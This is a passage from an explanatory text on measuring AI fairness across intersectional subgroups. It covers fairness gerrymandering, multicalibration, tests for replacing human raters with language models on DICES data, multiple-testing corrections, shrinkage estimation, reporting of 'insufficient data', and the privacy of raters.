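| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can have a 50% approval rate for men, women, Black people and White people, yet approve no Black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can be deliberate or accidental, and they found similar violations of subgroup fairness when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

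Real disparities are often easier to see. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, cite a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

An evaluator can't demand equal results for every conceivable subgroup. Once the results are in, somebody could define a subgroup as exactly the people the system got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules can define from protected attributes, such as combinations of race and gender. For each of these groups they require

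(group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the largest violation the evaluator will tolerate. Because of the multiplication by group size, a 30-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 1-point gap for 30% of people. Both give 0.003. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never violate the criterion, even if the system rejects all its members and approves everybody else.

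The criterion weights groups by size because small groups are hard to measure. In a sample of 10,000 people, a group of 1% has 100 members, and the standard error of its approval rate is about 5 points when half are approved. Multiplying by the group's share, 0.01, reduces that to 0.05 points. An evaluator can therefore check the criterion quite precisely for small groups, but only because it gives their approval rates so little weight.

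Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that weighting a group's gap by its share of the data lowers the standard for the groups that fairness rules are supposed to protect, since disadvantaged groups are often under-represented in data. They also argue that it discourages companies from collecting more data. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the company recruits more members until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the model is no worse. When Himmelreich and colleagues varied how much of a small group's data they kept, the weighted gap usually grew as they kept more.

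Kearns and colleagues define the weight as the group's share of the population, so an evaluator can fix the incentive problem fairly easily by taking that share from a census instead of from the dataset. Recruiting more members would then no longer raise the weighted gap, but the lower standard for small groups would remain.

Finding the worst-treated group is a separate difficulty. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups form 30 cells and 41 broader groups, such as women or young Black people, so there are 71 groups to check. Kearns and colleagues prove that with many attributes, finding the largest violation can take an impractical amount of computing time in the worst case. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use an optimisation method that is guaranteed to find the group with the largest weighted violation. They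 rely on fast modern software to keep the search practical, but this does not reduce the uncertainty in the results for small groups.

### Multicalibration

A model that outputs probabilities instead of decisions is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 70% of the cases it puts at 70% turn out positive. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a large collection, including intersections. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it at about the same time as Kearns and colleagues proposed their criterion.

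In the earlier invented table with no main effects, 40% of each group (women, men, majority raters and minority raters) call an item unsafe. A model that predicts 40% for everyone is calibrated for all four groups, but not for minority women, of whom 30% call the item unsafe, or for minority men, of whom 50% do.

To train a multicalibrated model, an algorithm looks for a group and a predicted probability at which the predictions are too high or too low. It corrects those predictions, then repeats the search until no large errors remain.

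Multicalibration suits rating data better than comparing accuracy does, because it doesn't penalise a model when a group's members disagree. If they split 60–40 on every item, no model can predict more than 60% of their ratings correctly, but a model that gives the majority rating a probability of 60% is still calibrated for them.

However, checking calibration divides a group's ratings further, by predicted probability. Ten raters with 50 ratings each would supply about 50 ratings for each of ten probability bands, all from the same ten people. The model also needs information about the rater as an input. A standard reward model gives a response the same score whoever is rating it, so it generally can't be multicalibrated across groups that disagree.

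### Passing overall and failing in a group

Pooled results can also mislead when companies consider replacing human raters with language models. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test of whether such a replacement is justified. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, and three human ratings of each.
2. Replace one of the three ratings with the language model's.
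3. Measure agreement within the human panels and within the mixed panels, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.
4. Repeat many times. The model passes if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that it increases disagreement by less than 10%.

The researchers applied the test to 300 conversations from the second part of DICES. Four of eleven language models passed with panels drawn from the whole pool: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B. The researchers then ran the test separately in 13 groups, each defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed in the Latine group.

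Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group exposed a misalignment that pooling had averaged out, and their simulations show how this can happen. When a large group and a small group held different views, a model that copied the large group usually passed the pooled test. A model that copied the small group rarely passed if the large group dominated the pool, so the pooled test can also reject a model for representing a minority.

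The DICES result itself is weaker evidence. A model fails the test unless the ratings show that it is good enough, so a failure may only mean that there was too little evidence. Even a model with a 90% chance of passing in each group would pass all 13 only about 25% of the time if the results were independent. The three failures in the same group could still be bad luck, because all three models were tested against ratings from the same two dozen or so Latine people. The test also resamples ratings without tracking who gave them, so it doesn't account for how other Latine raters might have answered.

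Passing is not strong evidence that a model represents a group, either. Human agreement in the whole DICES pool was 0.20, so disagreement was 0.80. The pass mark allows a 10% increase in disagreement, which would lower agreement to 0.12. A model that answered at random would lower it to about 0.07, so the pass mark is more than halfway from human performance to random answers.

None of the 13 groups was intersectional. An earlier paper, *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), compared GPT-4 with ten groups of DICES raters defined by both race and gender. Across 350 conversations, GPT-4's safety ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of all raters who called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater.

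The researchers then calculated GPT-4's correlation with each group's average rating and compared it with the correlations for random groups of the same size. All ten results fell within the range expected by chance, but that range was wide. For Latine women it ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4 could match their views noticeably better or worse than other people's without the test detecting it. Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to determine whether GPT-4 matches some groups better than others.

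The two studies' results are compatible, since they used different models, measures and default assumptions. Unless the data show otherwise, Omar and colleagues presume that a model is unsuitable for a group, while Movva and colleagues presume that it suits all groups equally. With few raters, a model tends to fail the kind of test Omar and colleagues used, and the kind Movva and colleagues used tends to find no difference between groups.

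### The worst of 30 identical cells

Now suppose that a model serves every group equally well, in that its safety labels match the judgement of exactly 80% of people in each of 30 cells. A company recruits 25 raters per cell, and each rater judges one item. The standard error of each cell's agreement rate is 8 points. By chance, the lowest cell will typically show about 64% agreement (16 of 25 raters) and the highest about 96%. A report on this model would show a gap of roughly 32 points between two cells with the same true agreement rate.

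With more cells, the lowest result would be lower. It would typically be about 56% with 384 cells of 25 raters each, which is the number of cells in the simulated survey by Evans and colleagues.

Measures that compare the best and worst groups are particularly prone to this error. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a criterion that limits the ratio between any two groups' results. In the example with 30 cells, the observed ratio would be about 1.5 when the true ratio is 1. They also quote earlier work by Kristian Lum and colleagues, who found that common fairness measures exaggerate real disparities and can show disparities where none exist.

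### Separating real gaps from chance

Reporting an interval for each cell is the simplest safeguard. If 16 of 25 raters in a cell agree with the model, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 80%. The usual formula is unreliable in very small cells. If all five raters in a cell agree with the model, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the agreement rate is known exactly. The Wilson interval, which works better with small samples, gives a more sensible range of 57% to 100%.

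Evaluators who test many cells also need to correct for the number of tests. In the example, a test at the 5% level would flag any cell at 64% or below as worse than 80%. With 30 cells, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the cut-off to 52% and the chance of any false alarm to below 5%.

The correction makes real problems harder to find. If one cell's true agreement were 60%, the uncorrected test would flag it 73% of the time and the corrected test only 27%. An evaluator with a particular reason to worry about one cell should therefore name it before seeing the results and test it separately.

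The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms even when groups overlap, but it is stricter than necessary in that case. Himmelreich and colleagues present it for independent groups and say that overlapping groups need more care. A less strict approach is to shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times, as in the tests of the Group Association Index, and record the worst cell's score each time. If the real worst cell scores lower than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

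### The smallest gap a test can find

A result that is not statistically significant is hard to interpret unless readers know how large a gap the test could have detected. The next table gives the approximate gap below 80% that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting if each rater judges one item.

| Raters in the cell | One cell chosen in advance | 30 cells with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
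| 5 | 44 points | 68 points |
| 10 | 31 points | 48 points |
| 25 | 20 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 400 | 5 points | 8 points |

With ten raters in each of 30 cells, the test would be likely to flag a cell only if the model matched about a third or fewer of that cell's raters.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, applies this idea by using a conventional significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. The method calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal at each group size. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where there is too little data to show any unfairness. The approach also corrects an error that fixed limits cause in large groups. For example, a rule that ignores gaps below 20 points would dismiss a 10-point gap even if thousands of ratings supported it.

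In *KAISEN*, a study of simulated medical records, Roy and colleagues compared 15 patient attributes, such as income and insurance, across 16 diseases. An attribute's number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap, and 0.78 with that gap divided by the smallest one the test could detect. Ranking groups by statistical significance therefore partly reflects how much data each group has.

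The number of ratings useful for measuring missed harm may be much smaller than a subgroup's total, because a model can miss harm only on harmful items. If a fifth of the items are harmful, a subgroup with 100 ratings has only about 20 for estimating how often the model misses harm.

### Estimating results for small cells

Herlihy and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model's performance more reliably on small subgroups. Their main example is a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. An evaluation sample of 5,000 patients contained 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, eight had fewer than ten patients.

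Their method, structured regression, estimates the model's performance in each cell as a sum:

estimate = overall level + terms for race, age and gender + cell term + terms for other features

The other features include the average number of earlier hospital visits by patients in the cell. The method chooses the terms that minimise

sum over cells of (cell size / σ²) × (estimate − observed result)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the terms)

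where σ² is the variance of a single patient's result. The first part keeps the estimates close to the observed results, especially in large cells, and the second penalises large terms. If λ is zero, the method returns each cell's raw result. If λ is very large, every cell gets the same estimate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by testing how well the estimates predict data left out of the fit. The method is a form of shrinkage, like the multilevel models described earlier, but its penalty can set a term to exactly zero.

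To test it, they repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the results for all of them. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw results, especially for cells of 25 patients or fewer. Two older shrinkage methods that ignore how cells are related did about as well overall, though structured regression tended to be best for small cells. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from shrinkage itself.

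The intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing the standard intervals by 20% through recruitment would take about 56% more people. This is a useful gain, but six patients would still be too few. How often the intervals contain the true value is also averaged over all cells, so they could miss it more often for a cell that differs sharply from its neighbours.

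Regression can also show what kind of disparity a model has. An evaluator can fit one regression with terms for race and gender and another that adds their interaction, then test whether the second fits significantly better. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that the result could guide what data to collect next.

Neither race, age and gender nor the other features significantly improved the fit for the rate at which the hospital model missed patients who later returned. Herlihy and colleagues stress that this does not establish equal performance. The wide intervals for most groups show that the sample was too small for a conclusion.

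### When to report "insufficient data"

An evaluator can presume either that a small group has reached a threshold or that it has not. Himmelreich and colleagues turn these presumptions into two tests. The optimist's test accepts a model unless the data show that some group falls below the threshold. The pessimist's test accepts it only if the data show that every group is above it.

Using both tests gives an evaluator three possible verdicts. A cell passes if its whole interval lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise, the report should say "insufficient data". The next table applies this rule to a threshold of 70% agreement, with 90% Wilson intervals.

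| Raters | Agree with the model | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (100%) | 65–100% | Insufficient data |
| 25 | 20 (80%) | 64–90% | Insufficient data |
| 25 | 12 (48%) | 33–64% | Below the threshold |
| 100 | 80 (80%) | 73–86% | Above the threshold |

The cell with perfect agreement doesn't pass, because five raters are too few to rule out true agreement below 70%. A cell with true agreement of 80% would need about 120 raters to have an 80% chance of passing. Stating that number next to "insufficient data" would show the company how many raters it needs.

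The optimist's test presumes success, which gives a company a reason to leave subgroup samples small, a weakness Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments on 18 datasets, scores on both tests tended to rise as they used more of a group's data. But they added the data to training as well as evaluation, so the scores may have risen because the models improved. The experiments don't show that a company would benefit from measuring a finished model more thoroughly.

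### Where should the subdividing stop?

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, criticises definitions of fairness that require roughly equal outcomes across every combination of attributes. The Blog of the APA's *Unfairness in AI* (2022) summarises one of her objections as a dilemma between infinite regress and fairness gerrymandering. If evaluators stop at race and gender, they may miss a problem that affects only disabled Black women. If they keep adding attributes, they have no obvious place to stop before each group contains one person.

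The number of intersectional subgroups quickly becomes unmanageable. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations of three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, even without age. An evaluation with 25 raters per subgroup would need 64,800 people.

Limiting the evaluation to simply defined groups, as Kearns and colleagues do, makes the statistics manageable but doesn't show that those groups matter most. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups is a real inadequacy of the technical approach but still see merit in evaluating every group that can be evaluated. This is reasonable, because being unable to examine every group doesn't justify examining none. An evaluator can choose groups based on complaints, earlier research and what group members report, then publish the list before collecting results so that a company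 can't drop the groups that make its model look bad.

Kong's other objection, which is harder to meet with better statistics, is that by focusing on ever finer combinations of attributes, researchers turn away from the structures of oppression that produce unequal outcomes. Even a perfect table of results can't show who decided what counts as harm, or whether the system should exist. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than estimating a model's properties. Subgroup evaluation still has a narrower use, because people who want to challenge a system need to know whom it serves badly.

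### Differences within groups

Another objection is that results by subgroup treat members as interchangeable, and Movva and colleagues' data give this some support. Across all raters, individual correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107. Within the ten groups defined by race and gender, it ranged from 0.075 to 0.132, so people in the same group often differed as much as people in the whole pool. GPT-4 could therefore match a group well on average but match many of its members poorly.

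Reporting a group's average doesn't imply that its members are all alike. The problem arises when a company uses that average to decide what a particular user wants, which earlier sections showed to be unreliable. Evaluators can make misreading less likely by publishing the spread within each group alongside its average. They can also report the share of all raters, regardless of group, whom the model matches poorly. This would reveal badly served people whom the chosen attributes don't identify.

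### Identifying the raters

Reporting results for small subgroups also threatens raters' privacy. Suppose a company publishes a table showing that 16 of 23 raters in an ethnic group called a reply unsafe, including 15 of the 22 men and women. Anyone can work out that the one remaining rater, who is nonbinary, called it unsafe. A colleague who knows that this person took part could learn their opinions on religion, sex or politics from the rest of the table. Publishing individual ratings with detailed profiles is riskier, because a rare combination of attributes can identify one person.

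Companies can hide results for cells with fewer than, say, ten raters, but they often have to hide a second cell too, or readers can work out the missing figure by subtraction. Adding random noise also protects raters, but it makes results for small cells much less accurate, because the noise has to hide any one person's answer, which can move the result in a cell of five by 20 percentage points. A company could instead give the detailed data to an independent auditor in confidence and publish only the auditor's verdicts.

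Privacy can be a good reason not to collect more data about a group, as Himmelreich and colleagues accept, but protecting a favourable fairness score is not. A company that withholds a cell's result can still list the cell as having "fewer than ten raters". Readers can then see that the model's performance for those people is unknown, without learning how any of them answered.
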